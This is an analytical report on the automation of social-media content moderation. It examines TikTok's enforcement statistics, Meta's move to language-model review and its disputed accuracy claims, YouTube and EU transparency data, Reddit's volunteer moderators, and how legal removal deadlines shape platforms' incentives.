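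TikTok's quarterly enforcement reports cover one company over five years, so a changing mix of platforms can't distort the trend. The figures are worldwide and cover only videos, a category that includes image posts and stories, according to TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2022) for July to September of that year. The table is missing ten quarters, five of them in 2024 and early 2025.

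| Quarter | Videos removed | By automation | Other removals | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2021 | 81.5m | 17.0m | 64.6m | 21% |
| Apr–Jun 2022 | 113.8m | about 48m | about 66m | 42% |
| Oct–Dec 2022 | 85.7m | 46.8m | 38.8m | 55% |
| Jan–Mar 2023 | 91.0m | 53.5m | 37.5m | 59% |
| Apr–Jun 2023 | 106.5m | 66.4m | 40.0m | 62% |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 176.5m | 128.3m | 48.2m | 73% |
| Jul–Sep 2024 | over 147m | over 117m | under 30m | over 80% |
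| Jul–Sep 2025 | 204.5m | 186.6m | 17.9m | 91% |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 175.3m | 152.6m | 22.7m | 87% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 184.0m | 178.0m | 6.0m | 97% |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 188.3m | 183.3m | 5.0m | 97% |

"Other removals" are the total minus the automated count. They are the closest available estimate of the removals that a person decided.

### Until 2023, people's removals did not steadily fall

In spring 2021, TikTok was still introducing automatic removal market by market, and only for some categories of violation, according to its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2021). A year later, total removals had reached 113.8 million, according to Dawn. Software accounted for nearly all of the increase, while other removals stayed at around 65 million, so the human share fell from 79% to 58%.

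By the end of 2022, total quarterly removals had fallen by 28 million to 85.7 million, according to OyeYeah's *TikTok removed 89.7% of the violent videos in Pakistan in Q4 2022*. Automated removals had barely changed, so almost the whole drop was in non-automated removals. Keenan (2023), then TikTok's head of trust and safety, explained in *Evolving our approach to content enforcement* that the company was making more low-harm videos ineligible for the For You feed, its main recommendation feed, instead of deleting them. Keenan added that TikTok's systems had become more precise and that fewer items needed review.

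TikTok therefore stopped making those 27 million or so removals rather than shifting them to software. Reviewers may even have kept judging many of the same videos but chosen a milder measure, which a count of removals would not include.

Removals then grew quickly. Business Recorder and CBR's *TikTok releases its Q2 2023 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* relayed totals of 91.0 million and 106.5 million for the first two quarters of 2023, and The Business Standard's *Tiktok takes action against 7 million videos from Bangladesh* (2024) relayed 176.5 million for the last. TikTok reorganised its rules in April 2023, but the automated share rose by only about four points between the quarters before and after the change. Non-automated removals rose from 37.5 million in the first quarter to 48.2 million in the last, while their share of the total fell from 41% to 27%.

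The pattern changed after 2023. Total removals rose only 7% between the end of 2023 and spring 2026, but other removals fell by 90%.

For the time in between, TikTok's *Bringing even more transparency to how we protect our platform* (2024) put automation at over 80% of removals, "up 15% from this time last year". That could mean a rise of 15 percentage points from about 65%, or a relative rise of 15% from about 70%. Both starting points fall between the 62% and 73% for the quarters on either side of the missing one.

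### How much of the fall can growth explain?

In spring 2022, 57.8% of TikTok's 113.8 million removals, about 66 million, were not automated. Had that share stayed the same, growth in total removals would have raised the number to 109 million by spring 2026, giving people 43 million more removals a quarter. Instead, the automated share rose enough that the number fell below 66 million.

A fairer test is to assume that software accounted for all the growth in removals, as it did between 2021 and 2022, while the number made by people stayed constant. The table compares the human share this would have produced in spring 2026 with the share TikTok reported.

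| Starting quarter | Share at the start | Share in spring 2026 if other removals had stayed constant | Reported share in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2021 | 79% | 34% | 2.6% |
| Apr–Jun 2022 | 58% | 35% | 2.6% |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 27% | 26% | 2.6% |

From 2022, growth in volume could account for 23 points of the 55-percentage-point fall in the human share. From the end of 2023, it could account for less than 2 points of a 25-point fall. The later start is better for judging whether machines replaced people, because it leaves out the policy change in late 2022. On that evidence, machines did replace people, even in absolute numbers. Quarterly automated removals rose by 55 million while other removals fell by 43 million, and the total grew by 12 million.

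### What happened to uploads?

Removals are a poor measure of workload because TikTok decides what to remove. The number of uploads would be a better measure, but TikTok has usually published only the percentage it removed. The Integrity Institute (2023), a group of people who have worked on platform safety, criticised TikTok's reports for giving too many totals and too few rates.

Dividing removals by the stated percentage gives an estimate of uploads, but TikTok rounds the percentage, and rounding matters more when the percentage is small. A stated 0.5% could be anything from 0.45% to 0.55%. The "about 1%" that TikTok gave for 2022 could be 0.5% to 1.5% if it rounded to the nearest whole number.

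| Quarter | Stated removal rate | Estimated uploads | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2022 | about 1% | 11.4bn | 7.6–22.8bn |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 1.0% | 17.6bn | 16.8–18.6bn |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.7% | 29.2bn | 27.3–31.5bn |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.5% | 35.1bn | 31.9–39.0bn |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 0.5% | 36.8bn | 33.5–40.9bn |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.4% | 47.1bn | 41.8–53.8bn |

In the quarter shown in the last row, users published more than 42.2 billion videos, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. The estimate of 47.1 billion is 12% too high, and the true number is close to the bottom of the range. The estimates imply that uploads rose by 28% in three months, but the real increase could have been as little as 3%.

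The long-run trend is clear despite the rounding in the figures. Uploads grew at least 1.9-fold between spring 2022 and spring 2026, and perhaps as much as 5.6-fold, so they outpaced removals even on the lowest estimate. TikTok removed between one in 115 and one in 350 uploads without attributing the removal to automation in 2022, and about one in 8,500 in 2026.

Growth may therefore have been a reason to automate, even though it can't arithmetically explain the fall. TikTok also had a financial reason not to hire reviewers as fast as uploads grew. Trust and safety was its largest labour expense, according to its 2022 *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs*.

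### The jump from 87% to 97%

Non-automated removals fell from 22.7 million in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.0 million in the first quarter of 2026. Figures in Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* put the automated share at 91% in the summer of 2025, so part of its rise in early 2026 was a recovery from a dip the quarter before. The rest of the rise is still very large for three months.

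TikTok may have started to count differently. Its press material for spring 2026, as allAfrica relayed it, describes automated enforcement as "trend models and AI moderation", which is broader than the 2021 description of technology that removes some categories of content. The jump is real if "AI moderation" means that a newer model now judges videos that used to go to reviewers, but some of it comes from the change in counting if the automated total now includes removals in which software extends a reviewer's decision to similar videos. The format of the published data had changed just before. In *TikTok — Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, a dataset on Maynard's site, the breakdown by policy starts only in the last quarter of 2025.

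TikTok's EU figures give some reason to suspect that the worldwide rise in automation reflects a changed definition. TikTok reports acting on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, and on 94.1% in the first half of 2026. Between the same two half-years, the worldwide share for videos rose from 89% to 97%. The share left to people fell by almost three quarters worldwide but by only a twentieth in the EU. A changed definition in the worldwide count would produce this gap, but TikTok could also have automated mainly outside Europe, and the two series don't cover the same kinds of content.

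An American joint venture also took over TikTok's US operations that quarter, in January 2026, and now publishes its own enforcement reports. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the second of these. It is unclear whether the worldwide totals still include the United States, but excluding it is unlikely to explain the jump. The US supplied 14% of removals in spring 2021, and it would have had to supply nearly three quarters of all non-automated removals in late 2025 for its exclusion to account for the drop in those removals.

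Even without the 2026 figures, the data support the case that software replaced people. Between the end of 2023 and the summer of 2025, before any of these breaks, other removals fell by 63% while total removals rose by 16%.

### The EU figures

TikTok removed about 13 million pieces of content in the EU in the last quarter of 2023, including videos, live streams and adverts (TikTok, 2024). In the second half of 2025 it removed about 112 million, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. The 2025 total covers videos, live streams, adverts, shop listings and, for the first time, comments.

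Adding comments to the count could change the automated share a great deal. Worldwide, TikTok removed over 1.3 billion comments in the summer quarter of 2024, about nine for every video it removed. If software handles nearly all comment removals, including them raises the overall automated share even if TikTok moderates videos as before. This makes comparisons of the EU percentage before and after mid-2025 unreliable. Comment removals can also fall for reasons unrelated to behaviour or staffing. Corporate Samachar (2026) attributed a decline in late 2025 to TikTok's decision to demote inappropriate comments instead of removing them.

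The 93.8% also looks inconsistent with the 85.1% of own-initiative actions that TikTok reported as solely automated in the same half-year, probably because the two figures count different things. If the 93.8% applies to the 112 million pieces of content, people decided about 7 million of those removals. But TikTok reported about 39 million actions that were not solely automated, so more than 30 million of them would have been actions other than content removals, such as account bans or keeping videos out of the feed. People would then still be deciding far more cases than those 7 million removals, though often with milder consequences for the user.

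In South Korea, automation accounted for about 87% of video removals in early 2026, ten percentage points below the worldwide figure, according to The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026).

### Fewer moderators

TikTok's October 2024 report for the EU listed 6,354 moderators. The number was 5,807 in December 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, 41% lower than in the October report. The latest count is slightly higher than the previous half-year's, so the cuts may have stopped for now.

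Staff numbers fell much less than removals by people. Worldwide, removals not credited to automation dropped by more than 80% between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2026. The comparison is rough because the moderator numbers are for the EU only, but a gap is expected because moderators spend much of their time on videos they leave up and also handle user reports, appeals and live streams. TikTok had more than 40,000 trust and safety staff at the end of 2023, according to its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2024). Even if people made every removal not credited to automation, each employee would have removed an average of about 19 videos per working day, and many of those employees were not reviewers.

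TikTok's explanation for relying on software has hardly changed since 2022. In its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* for spring 2022, the company said it used automated moderation when its systems had "a high degree of confidence" in a violation. In 2026 it told The Korea Times the same thing and added that people handle ambiguous cases, such as misinformation, bullying, and content that depends on culture or language. Software can recognise a bottle, for instance, but may not be able to tell kombucha from alcohol. Reviewers also get disputed cases and videos that users have reported, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*.

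That account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the share of removals classed as "high confidence" rose from 42% to 97%. The rise could mean that the classifiers improved that much, that TikTok lowered the score it treats as high confidence, or that it stopped removing the doubtful videos that once went to people. TikTok restored 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, more than the 6.0 million removals it did not attribute to automation.

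Moderators and their unions say software is not ready to do the work. In July 2025 moderators in Berlin went on strike over TikTok's plan to close their trust and safety team of about 150 people. Their union, ver.di, said the company planned to hand the work to AI and outside contractors. The moderators objected that they had helped to train the systems replacing them and that those systems could not judge context reliably. When TikTok put several hundred British jobs at risk a month later, the Communication Workers Union called the AI alternatives immature and accused the company of timing the cuts to undermine a vote on union recognition. TikTok said the British cuts were part of a reorganisation to concentrate the work in fewer locations.

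The unions' charge and the company's account can both be true. Closing a Berlin or London office removes local moderators whether software or a contractor elsewhere takes over their work, so the number of jobs lost at one site can't show how much work TikTok automated. The company's own description supports the moderators' claim about training. TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2023) for January to March of that year says their work also feeds the automated systems.

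## What happened at Meta, YouTube and other platforms?

TikTok says its software removes the clear cases and leaves the ambiguous ones to people. Meta used to do much the same, but now gives many ambiguous cases to large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that these models had taken over about half of all requests for human review in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

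### How language models entered the review queue

Meta's older classifiers struggled with satire and changes in everyday language, which is one reason doubtful posts went into a queue for human review.

Meta first used language models to shorten the queue for human review. In 2025 it said the models removed posts from the queue when it was sure they broke no rules, so that reviewers could concentrate on likelier violations, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. That spring Meta also claimed that the models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, reported.

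Having a language model clear harmless posts reduces reviewers' work without changing the human share of removals. On the hypothetical platform from the opening section, reviewers judged 500 posts in a day and left 250 of them up. If a model had cleared those 250, it would have replaced half of the human reviews, but people would still have decided 25% of the restrictions. If it had instead taken a random half of the 500 posts and judged them as the reviewers would have, the human share of restrictions would have dropped to 12.5%. If it had taken a random 90%, the share would have dropped to 2.5%.

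The Financial Times figure could describe either arrangement or a mixture, so nobody can use it to calculate the share of removals decided by humans. The difference between the arrangements also affects which mistakes become visible. When a model wrongly clears a harmful post, Meta doesn't restrict the post, so it files no statement of reasons.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes how the company deploys the models that do remove posts. Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only if it consistently beats the current methods. It then moves to what it calls "AI-first enforcement" and keeps tracking the model's accuracy. People still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

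The models learn from reviewers' past decisions. Some of these came from appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Appeal decisions are useful for training because somebody has looked at the post again, but they cover only the users who complained. If reviewers regularly misread a dialect or a kind of joke, a model trained on their decisions can learn the same mistake.

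This method also needs new human decisions, because slang and rules change. Reviewers who judge a tenth as many posts produce a tenth as many new examples. Meta says it will strengthen a specialised team with deep expertise in its rules. Such a team could make up the shortfall if it is large enough and covers enough languages.

### What does "13% fewer mistakes" mean?

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would extend these systems across its apps over the next few years. Meta (2026) gave several results from early tests:

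- The systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- They helped to reduce user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%.
- One system cut views of adverts with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

Only the sexual solicitation result compares software with people on both the violations found and the mistakes made. The other results suggest that Meta caught more scams and impostors, but they don't show how many legitimate accounts or adverts it mistakenly acted against.

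Meta later gave journalists more general figures, saying that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more actual violations. These figures come from Meta's own measurements. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that accounts of the tests don't explain how Meta ran them, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that there is no independent check.

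Meta comes closest to defining a mistake in its report for the third quarter of 2025, which measures mistakes by precision, meaning that a mistake is a wrongful removal. But Meta might also have counted violations that reviewers or models missed, in which case the claim would mean something quite different.

Suppose a test set contains 1,200 posts that break the rules, along with many that don't. Reviewers remove 900 of the 1,200, miss the other 300, and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. The table shows two sets of results for a model, both consistent with Meta's percentages.

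| | Reviewers | Model, if only wrongful removals count as mistakes | Model, if missed violations count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 900 | 990 | 990 |
| Violations missed | 300 | 210 | 210 |
| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 87 | 138 |

Under the narrow definition, wrongful removals fall by 13%, from 100 to 87, and precision rises from 90% to 92%, a modest improvement for users. Under the broad definition, total mistakes also fall by 13%, from 400 to 348, but the model removes 38% more harmless posts than the reviewers do. Meta states the two percentages separately, which fits the narrow definition better but doesn't prove that Meta used it.

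Moderation can also get worse for some users while the average improves. If reviewers make 90 mistakes in English and 10 in a smaller language, while a model makes 72 and 15, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the smaller language. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but it has not broken down the 13% by language.

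It is also unclear which model the figures apply to. By June 2026 Meta had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder. Meta quoted 13% and 10% in June and again in November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests". A new test may have given identical results, or Meta may have repeated the old ones.

Publishing the tests would resolve most of this, and the co-chairs of the Oversight Board asked for that soon after the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and offered to have the Board assess the new systems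 independently.

### What Meta's employees say

Several Meta employees anonymously gave the Guardian a much less favourable account, which it published on 25 November 2026. They described moderation by "skeleton teams". One had tried to raise problems with particular teams and found that those teams no longer existed, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

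Accounts of the article differ on the size of the cuts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) and Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* report that some teams lost half or two-thirds of their people, while Harrison Dupré writes that some kept only half or two-thirds. The Știrile ProTV report adds that Meta was letting go both low-paid contractors, such as those in Kenya, and full-time employees who handled the more complex cases. Losing the full-time employees would be hard to reconcile with Meta's promise to strengthen its specialised team, unless it is rebuilding that team elsewhere.

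The employees said the software often misunderstands context, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts that should stay up. They also said affected users now find it much harder to reach a person who can help. Insiders had already told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta disputed.

These complaints may be consistent with Meta's average. A single model tends to repeat the same mistake on every similar post, unlike a thousand reviewers, who make different mistakes on different posts. The model can therefore make fewer mistakes in total and still wrongly take down dozens of related accounts in a day. Employees described such mass takedowns and attributed them partly to AI.

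The evidence that AI caused these takedowns is weak. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 210 takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025. According to Infobae, it recorded 514 in the first half of 2026, almost five times the 2025 rate. Several news reports give a figure of 657, which includes takedowns on other platforms. But the group can document only the cases it learns about, and a better-known group will learn of more. Its records don't show that each takedown was a mistake or that software made it. In Brazil, where accounts supporting President Lula disappeared around the presidential run-off, Meta said that most removals followed court orders or election rules.

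Even Meta's employees may be unable to tell what caused a given removal. The systems combine language models with older algorithms and thousands of constantly changing factors, according to Știrile ProTV. One employee said this obscurity gives the company plausible deniability for contentious political decisions. Meta called claims of political bias baseless, cited its test results and said users can appeal.

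### Cost, quality or scale?

Cost is the motive with the most direct evidence, although much of that evidence comes from unnamed insiders. The Financial Times reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year, and its sources said that Meta wanted the money to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies that cost is the reason, but its March announcement promised less reliance on outside vendors, and contractors were the first to lose work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that have supplied moderators.

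At the time, Meta was trying to cut staff costs across the company. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, a Reuters investigation (Paul, 2026), describes Project OT, a January 2026 plan for AI to take over much of employees' daily work. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with cuts in May and November. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first cuts, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, backed away from the plan. Meta laid off 10% of its employees the next day but called off planning for the November round. By then, internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains the company had hoped for.

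Meta confirmed the project and said it combined cost cutting, redesigning teams and moving staff to new priorities. It said it had never assumed it would carry out every scenario. It declined to name the units that faced the deepest cuts, so the investigation is good evidence that Meta wanted to save on labour but only indirect evidence about moderators.

The case that automation improves the quality of moderation depends mostly on Meta's unpublished tests. Meta also reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States since January 2025. But that month it had also decided to scan less widely for less severe violations and rely more on user reports, because automated scanning had led to too many wrongful removals. A company that removes fewer posts will usually make fewer wrongful removals, even if its judgement doesn't improve.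 The halving is therefore at least as much evidence for limiting automation as for better models.

Meta's schedule is also somewhat at odds with its promise to switch only where a model has proved better. Meta can keep that promise and reach 90% by the end of the year only if enough models pass their tests by then. It may have had good reason to expect that, but a deadline puts pressure on whoever decides whether a model has passed.

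Scale is the best explanation for some of the new work. No review team had caught the 5,000 daily scam attempts, so stopping them didn't replace any human decisions. Meta says the models also let it add capacity in any language as needed, which it could not do quickly by recruiting and training reviewers. But a model that can process a language may still make poor decisions in it. Scale is also partly a matter of cost, since Meta could hire reviewers for many more languages if it were willing to pay them.

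Meta could have all three motives at once, but they would lead it to act differently when a model is only as good as the reviewers it would replace. Switching would not improve quality in that case, but it could still save Meta billions of dollars. The public evidence can't show how often Meta has switched in such cases, because it has published results for only a few types of content, such as scams and sexual solicitation.

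### YouTube counts who found the video

Since late 2017, YouTube's enforcement reports have divided removed videos by whether they were first flagged by automated systems or by people, including ordinary users, expert organisations and government agencies. These figures are often quoted as evidence of automation, but they don't measure how many removal decisions were automated.

YouTube removed over 8 million videos in the last three months of 2017, and machines had flagged 6.7 million of them first, or about 80%. That share was around 90% by the end of 2019.

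These figures show whether a person or a machine detected a video, but not which of them decided to remove it. When YouTube published the first figures in 2018, it explained that people still reviewed videos flagged by machines, and that machine learning had led it to employ more reviewers. People could therefore have made most removal decisions even while machines did 80% of the flagging. The figures are also a poor guide to later changes. In 2020, YouTube let software remove many more videos without human review, but the machines' share of flags could rise only slightly because it was already above 90%.

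YouTube's staff numbers don't settle the question either, because they are compatible with anything from extensive automation to almost none. The company reports 6,024 moderators. If they had personally decided all of the nearly 30 million actions on user content that it reported in the EU for the second half of 2025, each would have made about 40 decisions per working day. That is feasible, although moderators also review a great deal of material that they leave up.

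### Pinterest, X, LinkedIn and Snapchat

Pinterest and X both report very high automation, but their total numbers of actions differ greatly. The table combines the action counts that Trujillo and colleagues took from the platforms' EU reports for the second half of 2025 with the automated shares in the same reports. The last column shows what remains after subtracting the automated share.

| Platform | Own-initiative actions | Solely automated | Remaining actions |
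|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 184.3m | 99.4% | 1.1m |
| X | 20.9m | 93.4% | 1.4m |
| Facebook | 171.8m | 86.7% | 22.9m |
| Instagram | 55.9m | 80.5% | 10.9m |
| TikTok | 258.7m | 85.1% | 38.5m |

A platform with a low human share can still leave people a good deal of work. The share of actions left to people is 11 times as large at X as at Pinterest, but the number is about the same. Pinterest's human share is tiny mainly because its software acts on so many Pins. Facebook has a lower human share than Instagram but leaves people about twice as many actions. These counts only estimate human work, because platforms disagree on whether the automation column covers detection or decisions.

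The European Commission said in May 2024 that X had also cut its moderation team, by almost 20% since X's October 2023 report, and had reduced its coverage of EU languages from eleven to seven. The 2025 figures in the table postdate those cuts, so they can't show whether X automated more afterwards. The loss of languages also matters because the remaining reviewers can't easily take over posts they can't read.

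The number of users per moderator is not a reliable way to compare platforms, because the user numbers are unreliable too. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google attributes possible overcounting to the difficulty of recognising the same person on several devices, although the published numbers refer to signed-in users. Instagram and X also reported implausibly high totals for some countries. Counting some users twice would make a platform look shorter of moderators than it is.

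LinkedIn and Snapchat file most statements of reasons on the day of the decision, so their daily filings roughly track when they make decisions. LinkedIn's filings rise and fall strongly over the week, while Snapchat's stay fairly steady. LinkedIn's pattern fits reviewers working mainly on weekdays, but it is suggestive at best. People also use LinkedIn mainly for work, so software would have less to remove at weekends. In addition, LinkedIn's database entries cover under 4% of the actions in its own report, and the missing ones could follow a different weekly pattern.

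### Volunteers on Reddit

Reddit leaves much of its moderation to volunteers, who run its communities and can add their own rules. Gilbert, a researcher who helps moderate the community AskHistorians, describes the work in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). AskHistorians moderators remove every answer that isn't thorough, including jokes, bare links and short replies. They act quickly because Reddit's voting system favours early answers, and careful answers take historians longer to write.

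Few of those removals would make sense across a whole platform. A joke breaks no general rule on Reddit, and a moderator needs some knowledge of history to recognise an answer that sounds authoritative but is wrong. Volunteers can apply such standards because each community is small compared with the site. Reddit also gives them a tool that automatically removes posts according to rules they write.

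Reddit doesn't pay these moderators, so replacing them would save it little in wages. But their time is limited, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the AskHistorians team has had to judge whether a person wrote an answer as well as whether it is any good. Gilbert cites an estimate that about 5% of content on Reddit is AI-generated, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and credits volunteers for part of the difference. That is plausible, but the two sites also attract different kinds of writing, and automated estimates of AI authorship can be wrong.

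The volunteers make mistakes as well. They have banned real people they mistook for bots, and some of those they wrongly accused have left the community. Gilbert adds that public accusations of using AI, which the moderators remove, fall disproportionately on people with disabilities and people still learning English.

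## Do legal removal deadlines push platforms to automate?

Platforms may also automate because legal deadlines leave little time for human review. Some laws require a platform to remove a post within an hour or a day, and software can decide in seconds. But these deadlines directly govern only a tiny fraction of moderation decisions. If they have reduced the human share much, they have done so indirectly, by encouraging platforms to filter content before anyone complains or issues an order.

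### What the laws require

| Law | Deadline | What starts the clock | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: NetzDG | 24 hours for manifestly unlawful content | A complaint | Fines of up to €50 million | Mostly repealed in May 2024 |
| EU: terrorist content regulation | One hour | An authority's removal order | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover for persistent failures | Applies since June 2022 |
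| India: IT rules | Three hours | A court or government order | Loss of legal protection for users' posts | Amended in February 2026 |
| US: Take It Down Act | 48 hours | A request from the person depicted | Civil penalties | Platform duties apply since May 2026 |
| EU: DSA | No fixed number of hours | A notice of illegal content | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Applies in full since February 2024 |
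| France: Avia law | 24 hours, or one hour for terrorist and child abuse content | A user's notice, or an official order for the one-hour rule | Criminal fines | Struck down in June 2020 |

Removal deadlines create far more work that software could take over when they start with a user's complaint than when they start with an authority's order. An authority that orders a removal has already judged the post, so the platform only has to find it and block it. When a user complains, the platform itself must decide before the deadline whether the complaint is right.

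NetzDG, Germany's Network Enforcement Act, required social networks with more than two million registered users in the country to remove manifestly unlawful content within 24 hours and other unlawful content generally within seven days. Networks could be fined for systematic failures, but not for a single late decision.

The EU's terrorist content regulation covers hosting services, which store and publish users' material. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, explains that a host can delay complying with a removal order only because of manifest errors or technical problems. The host can contest the authority's judgement of the post only after removing it. A host that receives two or more orders within 12 months may also have to adopt "specific measures" against terrorist content. The host chooses these measures, and the regulation does not require them to include automated tools.

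India's February 2026 rule amendment cut the time platforms have to comply with official orders from 36 hours to three. It also set a two-hour limit for some urgent user complaints, such as those about intimate images.

The US Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. A platform must remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Finding those copies on a large platform practically requires hash matching, so this law does push platforms directly towards automation, though hash matching is the most defensible kind.

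The DSA only requires platforms to handle notices in a timely and diligent way. A platform that knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability.

France's Constitutional Council struck down the Avia law's deadlines before they took effect. It objected that platforms would have had only 24 hours to judge whether reported content was legal and could have been punished for a first failure, which would have encouraged them to remove whatever users reported. It also objected that under the law's one-hour rule, the authority alone would have decided what was unlawful, and a platform could not have obtained a court ruling in time. In 2022 the Council nevertheless accepted the French law that implements the EU's one-hour rule.

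### Why a one-hour deadline needs so many reviewers

Suppose a platform receives 100 complaints an hour around the clock. Once a day, at an unpredictable time, another 2,400 arrive together, perhaps because a video of an attack is spreading. A reviewer can judge 20 complaints an hour.

The steady flow keeps five reviewers busy. With a 24-hour deadline, five extra reviewers can work through the 2,400 in time. With a one-hour deadline, the platform needs 120 extra reviewers instead of five, and because nobody knows when the peak will come, they must be on duty at all hours.

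| Deadline | Reviewers on duty at all times | Share of their time spent on complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 125 | 8% |
| 3 hours | 45 | 22% |
| 24 hours | 10 | 100% |
| 48 hours | 10 | 100% |

Every row assumes 4,800 complaints a day. A shorter deadline requires more reviewers only because they can't leave complaints from the peak for quieter hours. Extending the deadline from 24 to 48 hours doesn't reduce the number of reviewers, since the total work already requires at least ten. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so the one-hour rule would mean employing about 625 people instead of 50.

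Software removes most of this cost. If it decides 80% of the complaints by itself, the platform needs 25 reviewers on duty to meet the one-hour deadline instead of 125. The platform could also have reviewers do other work between peaks, or pay a contractor that serves several platforms, but neither would save as much.

Such peaks do occur. Experts told FRA that authorities sometimes collect several posts and flag them together, so a host may have one hour to handle a whole batch of orders. One interviewee with moderation experience said that during sudden events such as large protests, software removes everything that looks problematic and people review it afterwards, which can take up to 24 hours. These removals count as automated even though people review every one.

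### When removing a post is cheaper than reading it

If the platform can't review all 2,400 complaints in time, it must decide what to do with the unread ones. Suppose 600 of the posts are unlawful and each one left up costs an average of €1,000 in expected fines, while a wrongful removal costs €5, mostly for handling the user's complaint. Removing all 2,400 posts unread would cost €9,000 for the 1,800 lawful ones, while leaving them all up would cost €600,000.

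At those prices, the platform saves money by removing any unread post with more than about a 0.5% chance of being unlawful. If a wrongful removal also cost €1,000, removing everything would cost €1.8 million, and leaving all the posts up would cost less. The platform would then remove a post only if the post was more likely than not to be unlawful.

Actual laws differ in how much more they penalize late removals than wrongful ones. NetzDG allowed fines only for systematic failures, so one late decision cost a platform much less than in the example. The Take It Down Act increases the imbalance by protecting platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The DSA makes wrongful removals somewhat more burdensome for platforms by giving users a right to an explanation and an appeal.

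This incentive can lead to over-removal without any software, since a host can comply with every complaint or order. Small hosts seem especially likely to do this. An expert at one host told FRA that smaller providers facing fines would enforce more on their own side because it is "better safe than sorry". The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) cites a survey of 48 small European hosts, more than half of which did not moderate users' content at all. Such companies often have no staff at night, so a one-hour deadline is hard for them to meet, but few have a classifier that could decide instead.

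### Few orders and many requests

Orders under the EU terrorist content regulation are too few to create a serious queue at a large platform. The European Commission counted at least 349 by the end of 2023, and hosts missed the one-hour limit in only ten cases. The Dutch authority issued about 330 in 2024 and 2025, roughly a fifth of the EU total, according to WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026). This implies a total of about 1,650 in two years, or a little over two a day for all hosts together. Irish police issued one in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

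A few specialists on call can handle that. FRA reports that hosts send content flagged by authorities straight to specialist in-house teams, while frontline moderators assess what automated tools detect. Experts from some large hosts said they try to check each order before complying, although an hour is often too short. The removals with the tightest legal deadline may therefore be among those most likely to involve a person.

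The regulation probably has more influence before an authority issues an order. German police usually start with a referral, a non-binding request for a host to check a post against its own terms. The table combines figures from the regulator's *Transparency Report 2024 on addressing terrorist content online published* (2025), its *Transparency Report* (2026) for the following year, and heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*.

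| Year | Removal orders by German police | Referrals | Referrals after which the content was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 249 | 7,240 | not given |
| 2024 | 482 | 17,045 | 87.4% |
| 2025 | 245 | 29,792 | 93.2% |

Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the drop in removal orders to hosts removing more content after a referral. That can be only part of the reason. The success rate of referrals rose, but so did their number, so the number that failed fell only from about 2,150 in 2024 to 2,020 in 2025, while orders fell by half. Referrals also cover other criminal content, for which the police can't issue these orders, so a change in what the police referred may explain the rest.

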